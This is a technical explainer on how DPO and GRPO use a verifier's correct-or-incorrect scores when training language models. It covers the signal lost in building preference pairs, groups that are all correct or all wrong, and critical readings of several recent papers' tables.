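# Information lost when verifier-scored samples are converted into preference pairs

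## How DPO and GRPO use a verifier's scores

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) both adjust a language model after its initial training on text, making good answers more probable and bad answers less probable. DPO learns from preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt, a better answer (the chosen one) and a worse answer (the rejected one). GRPO learns from numerical scores on a set of answers to the same prompt. In mathematics and programming, where a program can check and score answers, anyone who wants to use DPO has to build pairs from those scores. This conversion loses some of the information in the scores, and how much it loses depends on how the experimenter builds the pairs.

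DPO and GRPO can start from the same data. For each prompt, the trainer samples a group of $G$ answers from the model. A verifier, which is a program that scores answers, gives each one a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it is not. For code, it may run a set of tests. For mathematics, it compares the final result with a reference answer and has to recognize different ways of writing the same number. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the open-source checker Math-Verify because exact text matching would reject 1/2 when the reference is 2/4. An "answer" is all the text the model produced, including its reasoning, although the verifier usually checks only the last line. If $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct, then $k/G$ estimates the model's success rate $p$ on that prompt.

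### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed DPO for human judgements, with no verifier in view. The usual practice at the time was to fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and then train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

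Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that movement.

This problem has a known solution: the best policy is the reference reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around to express the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They then assumed the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The subtraction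 cancels the prompt term. What remains is a loss with no separate reward model in it. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

The gradient takes two steps. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$. The reference is frozen, so only the policy terms in $\Delta$ change with the parameters, and they contribute $\beta$ times the difference of two log-probability gradients. A training step moves against the gradient of the loss, in the direction

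$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with equal coefficients. The sigmoid factor scales the pair's update. When the policy equals the reference, $\Delta$ is 0 and the factor is 1/2, so the bracket's coefficient is 0.05 for a typical $\beta$ of 0.1. The factor falls to about 0.12 when the policy separates the two answers well, say at $\Delta = 2$, and rises to 0.88 when the policy orders them badly, at $\Delta = -2$. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

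The verifier's score does not appear in these formulas. It only determines which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$.

### The GRPO advantage

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, that needs less computation. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and compares each answer's actual reward with that prediction. GRPO drops this network and instead compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question. In the original experiments, a learned reward model scored 64 answers per question. Later work often uses the verifier's 0 or 1 scores directly as rewards.

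Each answer gets an advantage, the number by which GRPO multiplies that answer's log-probability gradient:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the answer's own score, $\bar r$ is the mean score of its group, and $\operatorname{sd}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores.

When $k$ of a group's $G$ answers score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{12}/8$, or about 0.433. Each correct answer therefore gets $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each incorrect one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) gives a closed form that produces the same two numbers, $\sqrt{(1-k/G)/(k/G)}$ for a correct answer and minus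 its reciprocal for an incorrect one. Each of the two correct answers counts three times as much as each of the six incorrect ones, so the positive and negative totals balance.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) shows that the advantages in every group add up to zero. It also points out that the signal is coarse, because every token (a word or word fragment) in an answer receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to the decisive step of the argument or to filler. DPO's signal is no finer, because DPO also works with the probability of the whole answer.

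GRPO also uses clipping and a KL penalty, which matter less here. Clipping limits how much the update can gain from changing a token's probability relative to the model that sampled it, which keeps repeated updates on the same answers from moving the policy too far. The KL penalty in the loss keeps the policy close to a reference model, much as $\beta$ does in DPO's starting objective. Bay and Yearick set both aside because neither changes the advantages on the first update after sampling.

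Papers use the name GRPO for more than one formula, so readers comparing them need to check which one each paper uses. The formula Lanchantin and colleagues give subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so in the same group with 2 correct answers out of 8, each correct answer gets +0.75 and each incorrect one gets −0.25. Leaving out the standard deviation keeps the three-to-one ratio within the group but changes how much weight the prompt gets relative to other prompts. They also dropped the original formula's division by answer length, which they found less stable.

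### When the answers are sampled

Rafailov and colleagues outline an offline pipeline for DPO, in which the reference model writes answers, someone labels them, and training runs on that fixed set of pairs. By the end of training, the policy may write quite different answers from the ones in the set. GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* is online. The current model writes a group of answers, the trainer makes a single update, and the updated model writes the next group.

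Lanchantin and colleagues treat offline and online DPO as two ends of a range set by $s$, the number of updates the trainer makes before copying its latest weights into the model that writes the answers. Offline DPO has $s = \infty$, online DPO has $s = 1$, and anything between is semi-online. For mathematics, they tried semi-online DPO with $s = 10$ and $s = 100$. Semi-online training is attractive in practice because the generating model can write all the answers needed between weight copies in parallel while training continues. DPO can be used with any $s$ because its loss doesn't require the answers to come from a particular model. GRPO's derivation assumes that the current policy wrote the answers, and Lanchantin and colleagues ran it only at $s = 1$.

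The setting affects the DPO formula as well as the data. The trainer can keep the reference model fixed or refresh it together with the generating model. If it refreshes the reference at every step, $\Delta$ is 0 at each update and the sigmoid factor is always 1/2, so every pair's gradient has the same coefficient. With a fixed reference, the factor keeps changing throughout training.

### Four prompts with eight answers each

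Suppose the trainer samples 8 answers to each of four prompts, A to D, and the verifier finds 0, 2, 4 and 8 of them correct, respectively. A valid pair has one correct and one incorrect answer to the same prompt, so a group of $G$ answers with $k$ correct allows $k(G-k)$ different pairs.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Possible pairs | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of an incorrect answer |
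|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 8 | 0 × 8 = 0 | – | 0 |
| B | 2 of 8 | 2 × 6 = 12 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| C | 4 of 8 | 4 × 4 = 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| D | 8 of 8 | 8 × 0 = 0 | 0 | – |

Only B and C, the mixed groups, can produce a preference pair, so the pair yield, the fraction of prompts with at least one valid pair, is one half. A and D are unanimous groups. GRPO gets no training signal from them either, because every answer's score equals the group's mean.

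The methods differ on B and C. GRPO gives a nonzero advantage to all 16 answers there. In their standard DPO set-up, Lanchantin and colleagues draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random from each mixed group, which in this example uses 4 of the 16. Both methods lose the other 16 of the 32 answers generated and checked, so converting to one random pair per prompt loses 12 more answers than GRPO does. The pairs also carry no information about the group they came from, so the DPO loss doesn't distinguish B's pair from C's, although the model solves one prompt about a quarter of the time and the other about half.

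### Why build pairs from a verifier at all

Building preference pairs from verifier scores grew out of methods that used even less of the data. In early 2024, the common way to learn from checked answers was to fine-tune the model on the correct ones and discard the rest. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argued in *V-STaR* that the rejected answers are often a large share of what the model produces on hard problems, and that a model could learn from how the wrong solutions differ from the right ones. They paired correct with incorrect solutions and used DPO to train a ranking model that picks the best of many candidate answers at test time. They call this model a verifier, although it is a trained network and not a checking program. When they had it write solutions itself, its ability to solve problems began to degrade after a small number of updates.

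Two months later, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used such pairs to train the model that writes the answers. They sampled 30 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and split them by whether the final number was correct. They then made 10 pairs per problem by matching the correct and incorrect lists in order, restarting a list when it ran out. Since some problems had no correct sample, they added the human-written solution to the correct list. They trained on these pairs for up to 5,000 steps before sampling again from the new model and repeating the process, which puts the method near the offline end of the range.

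Four rounds raised Llama-2-70B-Chat's accuracy on the GSM8K test set from 55.6% to 81.6%. The first round alone reached 73.1%, compared with 65.2% for fine-tuning on only the correct answers. That fine-tuning also raised the probability of the incorrect solutions, which supports the case for including them in the loss. However, standard DPO on the first round's pairs reached only 61.8%, less than fine-tuning on the correct answers. Pang and colleagues got their result by adding a term that directly rewards a high probability for the chosen answer. The term may help because $\Delta$ depends only on a difference, so the DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. When they left the term out, the chosen answers did become less probable on GSM8K. Lanchantin and colleagues later tried the term with online and semi-online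 DPO and saw no benefit. In their runs the chosen answers had not lost much probability without it, so the need for the term may depend on the rest of the set-up.

Another reason to use pairs is that a training step needs less memory, because DPO trains on two answers per prompt while GRPO trains on the whole group. Pairs don't reduce the compute needed for generation, because DPO still requires sampling enough answers to find a correct and an incorrect one.

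### What a comparison changes

Training one model with offline DPO and another with GRPO changes several things at once. In the four-prompt example, the DPO model learns from 4 answers written by the starting model. The GRPO model learns from 16 answers, then from new groups at every step, which may eventually include a correct answer to prompt A. If the GRPO model ends up more accurate, the final scores do not show whether the improvement came from the loss function, the larger number of answers, or the use of newly sampled answers.

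*DeepSeekMath* provides a cleaner test of freshness alone by comparing two versions of rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on correct answers. Both use the same loss, but the offline version draws its answers from the starting model and the online version draws them from the current one. The two performed similarly early in training, and the online version pulled clearly ahead later. GRPO outperformed online rejection sampling in the same experiments, but the reason is harder to identify. Shao and colleagues credit the way GRPO varies the strength of its updates and penalises wrong answers. However, GRPO also took its scores from a learned reward model, while rejection sampling used a correctness rule.

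Lanchantin and colleagues ran DPO and GRPO with the same verifier and at $s = 1$, which removed the difference in freshness. Their standard DPO run still trained on one random pair, while GRPO trained on the full group. To narrow this difference, they also tried a variant that averages the DPO loss over all $k(G-k)$ pairs and so uses every answer in a mixed group.

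## Groups that are all correct or all wrong

Averaging the DPO loss over all pairs uses every answer in a mixed group, but unanimous groups, such as those of prompts A and D, have no pairs and so contribute nothing to the loss. Pairing a correct answer to D with an incorrect answer to A doesn't solve this, because the term that depends on the prompt in the derivation of the DPO loss cancels only when both answers respond to the same prompt.

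GRPO loses the same two prompts. Its advantage formula is undefined for them (0/0) because the standard deviation is also 0, but in practice their groups contribute no reward gradient. So if DPO and GRPO start from the same scored groups, converting these two to pairs discards no reward signal that GRPO would have kept.

### The probability of a unanimous group

Suppose the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$ and its $G$ answers are independent. All of them are correct with probability $p^G$ and all of them are incorrect with probability $(1-p)^G$. Both can't happen at once, so

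$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The expected pair yield for prompts of that difficulty is 1 minus this number.

| Success rate $p$ | $G = 2$ | $G = 8$ | $G = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% |
| 0.2 | 68.0% | 16.8% | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

At $p = 0.05$ and $G = 8$, practically all of the 66.3% comes from groups with no correct answer. The formula is symmetric, so the figure is also 66.3% for a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time, but almost all of those groups have no incorrect answer. With only two answers per prompt, at least half of the groups are unanimous on average, whatever the success rate.

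Larger groups make more prompts usable, but they don't produce more pairs per answer generated. With $p = 0.2$ and 8 answers in total, sampling all 8 from one prompt gives a mixed group 83% of the time, while sampling 2 from each of four such prompts gives 1.28 mixed groups on average. Small groups are therefore a reasonable choice when prompts are plentiful, but each lost prompt matters more when there are only a few hundred hard problems.

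### Measured rates

A dataset's expected share of unanimous groups is the average of the formula over all its prompts, which vary in difficulty. Bay and Yearick calculated this share for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with 64 logged attempts at each by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. All 64 attempts failed on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded on 7.2%. Using each problem's observed solve rate as $p$, they got unanimous shares of 59% at $G = 4$, 44% at $G = 8$, 32% at $G = 16$, 23% at $G = 32$ and 17% at $G = 64$.

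They also drew groups directly from the logged attempts, and 43% were unanimous at $G = 8$ and 30% at $G = 16$. These figures are probably more accurate than the formula's, because a solve rate estimated from 64 attempts contains sampling noise, which biases the formula's result upwards. The bias is largest at $G = 64$. The logged attempts already come in groups of that size, and only 11.2% of those groups were unanimous, compared with 17% from the formula.

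Some of the never-solved problems would presumably yield a correct answer with more attempts, because a problem with a 1% success rate has a 53% chance of producing 64 failures in a row. Further sampling could therefore lower the 11.2%, which Bay and Yearick treat as a fixed floor.

Lanchantin and colleagues report a similar rate for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they trained on mathematics and general chat together, they used 100,000 problems from NuminaMath and 50,000 chat prompts, because training skipped roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch. They mention this figure only in passing, to explain the data mix, so it should be read as approximate.

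The share of such groups can be much higher outside mathematics. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to call external software tools and found that only around 20% of prompts gave any learning signal. They had already filtered the data, and for the single-turn set this included removing prompts that were too easy or too hard for the model.

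Verma and Ravindran (2026), in *How Much Online RL is Enough?*, give the most detailed breakdown by difficulty. They use "pairability" for what is here called pair yield. Their problems come from MATH, a set of competition problems whose difficulty runs from level 1 to level 5. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 8 answers to each at a temperature of 1.3. (A temperature of 1 samples from the model's own probabilities, and a higher one makes unlikely words more likely.)

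| Levels | Problems | Success rate | Mixed (pair yield) | All wrong | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 421 | 61.5% | 27% | 25% | 48% |
| 4 | 447 | 46.8% | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| 5 | 632 | 20.9% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| 3–5 | 1,500 | 40.3% | 26% | 47% | 27% |
| 2–4 | 1,500 | 40.3% | 47% | 34% | 19% |

The level-5 row shows that the average success rate is a poor guide to the number of lost prompts. If the model had a 20.9% chance on every level-5 problem, about 15% of the groups would be all wrong, but the measured figure is 66%. The gap is wider at level 3, where the average would predict about 2% unanimous groups and 73% were observed. The model seems to solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never, with few in between.

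Verma and Ravindran conclude from the last two rows that replacing level 5 with level 2 nearly doubles the pair yield, from 26% to 47%, without extra resources. The rows for levels 3, 4 and 5 add up to the combined row for levels 3–5, but the row for levels 2–4 is harder to believe. It has the same 40.3% success rate as the row for levels 3–5, although the swap removed the hardest problems and levels 3 and 4 both have higher success rates. Levels 3 and 4 alone contain 343 all-correct groups, but the row lists only 282 for all three levels. And if the new mix kept the same level-3 and level-4 problems, 73% of the level-2 groups would have to be mixed, but no other level exceeds 29%. Easier problems may well increase the yield, but this table doesn't reliably show by how much.

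Their temperature comparison has a problem too. They report that pair yield rose from 23.3% at a temperature of 0.8 to 47.2% at 1.3, while the all-wrong share fell from 46.3% to 34.0%. The direction is plausible, since more varied sampling gives the model more chances to find a correct answer. But the shares at 0.8 (23.3% mixed, 46.3% all wrong and 17.0% all correct) add up to only 86.6%. If the missing 13.4% were all mixed groups, the yield at 0.8 would be 36.7%, and the gain would shrink from 23.9 points to 10.5.

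The row for temperature 1.3 also has the same counts as the row for difficulty levels 2–4: 708 mixed, 510 all wrong and 282 all correct out of 1,500. The difficulty and temperature comparisons appear to share this end point, so an error in it would affect both. The 66% all-wrong rate at level 5 doesn't depend on that row and is the safest number to take from the two tables.

A group counts as "all wrong" when the verifier accepts none of its outputs. In the same study, the verifier could not read a final answer in about 30% of the outputs that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced before any training, because the model cut the answer short or formatted it badly. Some of those outputs may contain correct reasoning. Such faults can turn a mixed group into an all-wrong one, and both methods then lose the prompt.

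### Where the equivalence ends

DPO and GRPO both lose the reward signal from groups that are all correct or all wrong, but these prompts can still have different effects in the rest of a training run under the two methods.

One difference is GRPO's KL penalty. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, write the gradient of the GRPO objective as two separate parts. Leaving out clipping and length factors, it is

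$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x) \;-\; \beta\, \nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In a unanimous group the sum is 0 but the KL term remains, so the prompt still pulls the policy back towards the reference model. A prompt without a valid pair has no such effect in DPO, where the reference appears only inside $\Delta$. The pull contains no information from the verifier, because its formula is the same for all-correct and all-wrong groups. It is also likely to be weak, since Lanchantin and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001 in their GRPO runs. Some versions of GRPO, including the one Liu and colleagues write down, have no KL term.

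Differences in group size can break the equivalence much more visibly. Verma and Ravindran sampled 8 answers per prompt to build their DPO pairs but ran their main GRPO baseline with 2, to save compute. For a prompt with a 20% success rate, a GRPO group was all correct or all wrong 68% of the time, and a DPO group 17% of the time. The conversion to pairs therefore kept far more of these prompts in a single pass than GRPO did. GRPO made up for some of this by returning to its prompts with new samples, but the two methods did not lose the same prompts.

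The size of the gradient step also depends on how the trainer averages over a batch. Suppose a batch has $B$ prompts and $M$ of them give mixed groups. A GRPO trainer that averages over all prompts divides the summed gradient by $B$, counting the unanimous groups as zeros. A DPO trainer that drops those prompts before averaging divides by $M$. Dropping them makes the step larger by a factor of $B/M$, which is 2 in the four-prompt example and about 1.8 when 44% of groups are unanimous. This factor changes during training. As the model masters more prompts, the average over all prompts shrinks, while the average over the kept prompts does not.

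How much this affects the model depends on the optimizer. Adam, a common choice, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a factor that changes slowly mostly cancels. It cancels less when Adam's epsilon, a small constant added to the divisor, is large compared with the gradients. Lanchantin and colleagues found that a larger epsilon made DPO training more stable, and used 0.0001 for mathematics. They also clipped the gradient to a maximum length of 1. With 8 billion weights, a typical entry is then at most about 0.00001, a tenth of epsilon. In a setup like theirs, the step size would follow the gradient's scale fairly closely, and dividing by $M$ instead of $B$ would act much like raising the learning rate. Researchers who compare DPO with GRPO without tuning the learning rate separately for each method could mistake this effect for a difference between the losses.

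An offline DPO set permanently excludes a prompt if its one group was unanimous. An online method samples new answers when it revisits the prompt, so it can still get a mixed group even if the model has not improved on it. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, a group of 8 answers has a 66% chance of being all wrong, but the chance of ten all-wrong groups in a row is under 2%. Most of that advantage comes from generating 80 answers instead of 8, which offline sampling could also do with a larger $G$. The rest comes from training between visits, which offline sampling lacks, because the success rate may rise as the model learns from other prompts.

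Verma and Ravindran give an example of this, a word problem about removing surplus chairs from a school assembly. The starting model solved it in 2 of 8 attempts. After 150 steps of GRPO the model solved it in 4 of 8, and after 1,000 steps in all 8, so the problem no longer gave a pair. The overall pair yield stayed between 45.3% and 47.2% over the same 1,000 steps, so the set of prompts that give pairs can change even when the yield is nearly constant.

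Liu and colleagues also saw prompts move between mixed and unanimous results in their tool-calling runs, and concluded that filtering once before training is unreliable. But a prompt whose answers were all correct in one pass through the data was still all correct in the next more than 80% of the time for most of the single-turn run, and more than 90% of the time in the multi-turn run. They therefore saved compute by skipping prompts that the model had recently solved every time, but kept the all-wrong prompts, because a later success would bring back a training signal.

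An offline set also keeps some prompts that are no longer useful. The model continues to train on the pair from the chairs problem after learning to solve it every time, whereas GRPO would by then give all eight answers an advantage of 0. Online DPO avoids both this problem and the lack of newly useful prompts, since both come from the age of the data.

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling to keep the batch from shrinking. As Bay and Yearick describe it, the trainer samples extra prompts and replaces every unanimous group until the batch contains only mixed groups. If a share $u$ of groups is unanimous, filling each place takes $1/(1-u)$ prompts on average, which is 1.8 when $u$ is 44% and 5 when $u$ is 80%. Bay and Yearick measured 3.5 times the normal sampling in a simulated run with $G = 8$, but the simulation used no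 language model, and each "prompt" was a single adjustable probability.

Dynamic sampling keeps the number of useful prompts per update constant, but it gets no signal from the groups it discards. When Zhang and colleagues gave DAPO and GRPO the same generation budget of 16 answers per problem, the two methods had similar average accuracy in mathematics. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, DAPO scored 34.1% and GRPO 34.0%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they scored 47.5% and 46.9%. The gap was a little larger in programming, at 25.2% against 23.8%. DAPO also changes the clipping rule, so even these small differences may not come from dynamic sampling.

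The method does not depend on GRPO, so an online DPO trainer could also keep sampling until it had a full batch of valid pairs. A comparison between DAPO and a DPO run that only skips prompts without valid pairs would therefore reflect differences in both batch filling and loss.

### What dropping the groups does to accuracy

GRPO already ignores groups that are all correct or all wrong, so it can't be used to test the effect of training on them. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, therefore started from Reinforce, an older and simpler algorithm that multiplies each answer's log-probability gradient by its raw reward. They scored correct answers +1 and incorrect ones −1 and did not subtract the group mean. Under this rule, these groups do produce updates, which push the probability of every answer down if the group is all wrong and up if it is all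 correct.

Xiong and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on NuminaMath with 4 answers per problem, and removed the all-wrong and all-correct groups separately and then together. Training reward rose much higher than with plain Reinforce when they removed only the all-wrong groups. Removing only the all-correct groups had little effect. Removing both, a version they named Reinforce-Rej, gave a slightly better reward and kept the model's outputs more varied. They report the separate removals as training curves, without test accuracies.

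They do report final accuracy for the version without either kind, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Reinforce | Reinforce-Rej | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.2% | 28.5% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.9% | 56.4% | 56.3% |

It makes sense that all-wrong groups do harm under this rule. If the model never solves a problem, every answer gets −1. The log-probability gradients of a model's own samples average to zero, so apart from effects of answer length these updates are noise. They lower the probability of whatever the model happened to write, with no correct answer to favour instead. All-correct groups add similar noise, but they reinforce correct answers. Xiong and colleagues suggest that lowering the probability of answers is less stable than raising it.

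"A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning" also concludes that GRPO beats Reinforce mainly because it implicitly drops the all-wrong groups. One of the paper's own variants, which only subtracts the group mean from the rewards, makes this doubtful. In an all-wrong group, every reward and the mean are −1, so every answer's reward becomes 0. The same happens in an all-correct group, where they are all +1. This variant therefore ignores exactly the groups that Reinforce-Rej removes, yet it did not improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point.

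The difference between the two versions must come from something else. Reinforce-Rej leaves the rewards in mixed groups at +1 and −1, whereas mean subtraction changes them, and removing prompts may also change the size of the average. The experiment is good evidence that a flat penalty on all-wrong groups is harmful, but weaker evidence that dropping those groups explains GRPO's success.

The same study tested RAFT, which fine-tunes the model only on correct answers. RAFT keeps the all-correct groups that GRPO ignores, but it discards the incorrect answers that GRPO uses. An improved version, RAFT++, came close to GRPO, at 56.1% against 56.3% on the Qwen model and 27.6% against 28.4% on the Llama model. RAFT++ improved faster at first, but it slowed after about 100 rounds and then fell behind, while the variety of its outputs dropped quickly. Training on problems that the model already solves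 every time may contribute to that drop. Xiong and colleagues think the main reason is that RAFT++ ignores the incorrect answers in mixed groups. The comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

This is fairly reassuring for the conversion to pairs. Neither DPO nor GRPO applies the flat penalty that caused the damage, and ignoring unanimous groups worked better than using their raw scores. The ablations don't rule out that using these groups more carefully would help, and several methods try to do so.

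Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of GRPO, one stronger than the other, at a series of checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they recorded the share of all-wrong groups, meaning problems for which no sampled answer was correct, and divided each version's test score by the higher of the two scores. The share of all-wrong groups had a correlation of −0.86 with this relative score.

This correlation doesn't show that all-wrong groups hold a model back, because a better model solves more problems and so has fewer all-wrong groups, whatever made it better. Dividing by the higher score removes the general improvement over training, but it leaves the difference between the two versions, and that difference alone could produce the correlation. Successive checkpoints of one run are also far from independent, so the reported p-value of under 0.001 is hard to trust. Measuring the effect of the all-wrong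 share would require changing it while holding everything else fixed.

No experiment here does exactly that, but Zhang and colleagues come closer with their method, which gives extra attempts to problems the model has so far failed. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it cut the all-wrong share from 24.4% to 17.8%, and average accuracy rose from 46.9% to 48.0%. On the smaller model, the share fell from 33.6% to 26.1% and accuracy rose by half a point, which was not statistically significant. The method also makes other changes, so these modest gains may not all come from the problems that gained a correct answer.

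Changing the group size has a larger effect. When Zhang and colleagues cut GRPO's groups on the smaller model from 16 answers to 8, 4 and 2, accuracy fell from 34.0% to 32.1%, 31.3% and 28.2%. Smaller groups are more often unanimous, but they also provide fewer answers and a rougher estimate of each prompt's success rate, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from the lost prompts. Even with 2 answers per problem, where at least half of the groups should give no signal, training raised accuracy from 16.2% to 28.2%.

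## Methods that learn from unanimous groups

DPO and GRPO both learn from differences between answers to the same prompt, so neither can use the overall level of success. Adding a constant to every score in a group leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, so eight scores of 0 produce the same advantages as eight scores of 1. The scores for prompts A and D still contain information, because the model failed every time on one and succeeded every time on the other. To use that information, a method must compare the scores with a standard from outside the group.

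Basic probability limits how much there is to gain. The log-probability gradients of a model's own answers average to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the contributions of correct and incorrect answers have to cancel:

$$p\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \mid \text{correct}] + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \mid \text{incorrect}] = 0$$

So lowering the probability of incorrect answers raises that of correct ones on average, even before the model has written a correct one. But the effect is weak on hard prompts. At $p = 0.05$, the average gradient of an incorrect answer is about 5% as large as that of a correct answer (0.05/0.95), and noise in individual samples can easily obscure it. At $p = 0$, it is zero. Similarly, on prompts that the model nearly always solves, the average gradient of a correct answer is much smaller than that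 of an incorrect one.

A unanimous group is therefore useful for training only if another sample could have received the opposite score. For some prompts, this is very unlikely. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 MATH problems on which 512 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were either all correct or all wrong. As expected, the KL penalty dominated GRPO's updates on them. A fixed standard would have produced larger updates on these problems, but those updates would have been mostly noise.

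### Fixed rewards for correct and incorrect answers

The simplest standard from outside the group is a constant. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the sign advantage, $A_i = 2r_i - 1$, which is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, regardless of the other answers in the group.

They prove that all-wrong groups then push up pass@$G$, the probability that at least one of $G$ answers is correct. By the identity above, lowering the probability of a wrong answer moves the model, on average, in the direction $\nabla p/(1-p)$. Multiplying this by $(1-p)^G$, the probability of an all-wrong group, gives

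$$(1-p)^{G-1}\,\nabla_\theta p = \frac{1}{G}\,\nabla_\theta\big[1-(1-p)^G\big]$$

and the bracket on the right is pass@$G$. The result is correct, but it says less than it may seem to, because pass@$G$ rises whenever $p$ does. GRPO also raises $p$ on average. Without the division by the standard deviation, its expected update for a prompt is $(1-1/G)\nabla p$. With that division, Nie and colleagues calculate $1.425\,\nabla p$ at $p = 0.25$ and $G = 4$, compared with $2\,\nabla p$ for the sign advantage. GRPO gets there with fewer groups because it gives a rare correct answer a large advantage. In theory, then, the sign advantage offers no direction for a given prompt that GRPO cannot find.

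The measured difference is still very large in one setting. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K for 200 steps and compared the sign advantage with a baseline they call DrGRPO. In this comparison, DrGRPO divides by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does.

| Test set | $G$ | GRPO-style baseline | Sign advantage | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% | 7 and 7 |
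| GSM8K | 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% | 7 and 5 |
| MATH-500 | 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% | 1 and 1 |
| MATH-500 | 8 | 32.3% | 29.3% | 3 and 3 |

The 45-point gap in the first row probably reflects the test conditions more than mathematical ability. The untrained model scored 25.5% on GSM8K with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. But it scored 81.4% on 200 of the questions when Nie and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and allowed 512 tokens. In that test the baseline reached 85.3% and the sign advantage 93.2%, a gap of about 8 points. Training limited answers to 256 tokens, and the greedy evaluation looked for the final answer after a fixed marker. Much of the rapid improvement with the sign advantage may have come from the model learning to finish within the token limit and use the right format.

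The baseline also had few mixed groups to learn from. Each update used only four groups, and about 69% of the groups in one logged run were unanimous. If the groups were independent, nearly a quarter of the updates would have had no mixed group. Nie and colleagues accept that longer training might close part of the gap. At $G = 8$ the baseline recovered almost completely, although those runs also doubled the number of batches per update.

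The plain Reinforce that Xiong and colleagues tested is the sign advantage, and it performed worse than GRPO on both of their models. Problem difficulty is the most likely explanation for the conflict. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B solved 97.2% of the sampled GSM8K questions at least once in 100 attempts, so nearly all of its all-wrong groups came from problems it could solve. Xiong and colleagues trained on NuminaMath, where a 3-billion-parameter model presumably has a success rate near zero on many problems.

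Other results from Nie and colleagues fit this explanation. In one run with the sign advantage, the share of all-wrong groups fell from 70% to 10%, so penalising wrong answers helped the model find right ones. But the much weaker Qwen3.5-2B stayed at 17.4%. The MATH-500 result at $G = 8$ is less informative because the scores of the three runs with the sign advantage varied widely (43.4%, 23.2% and 21.4%).

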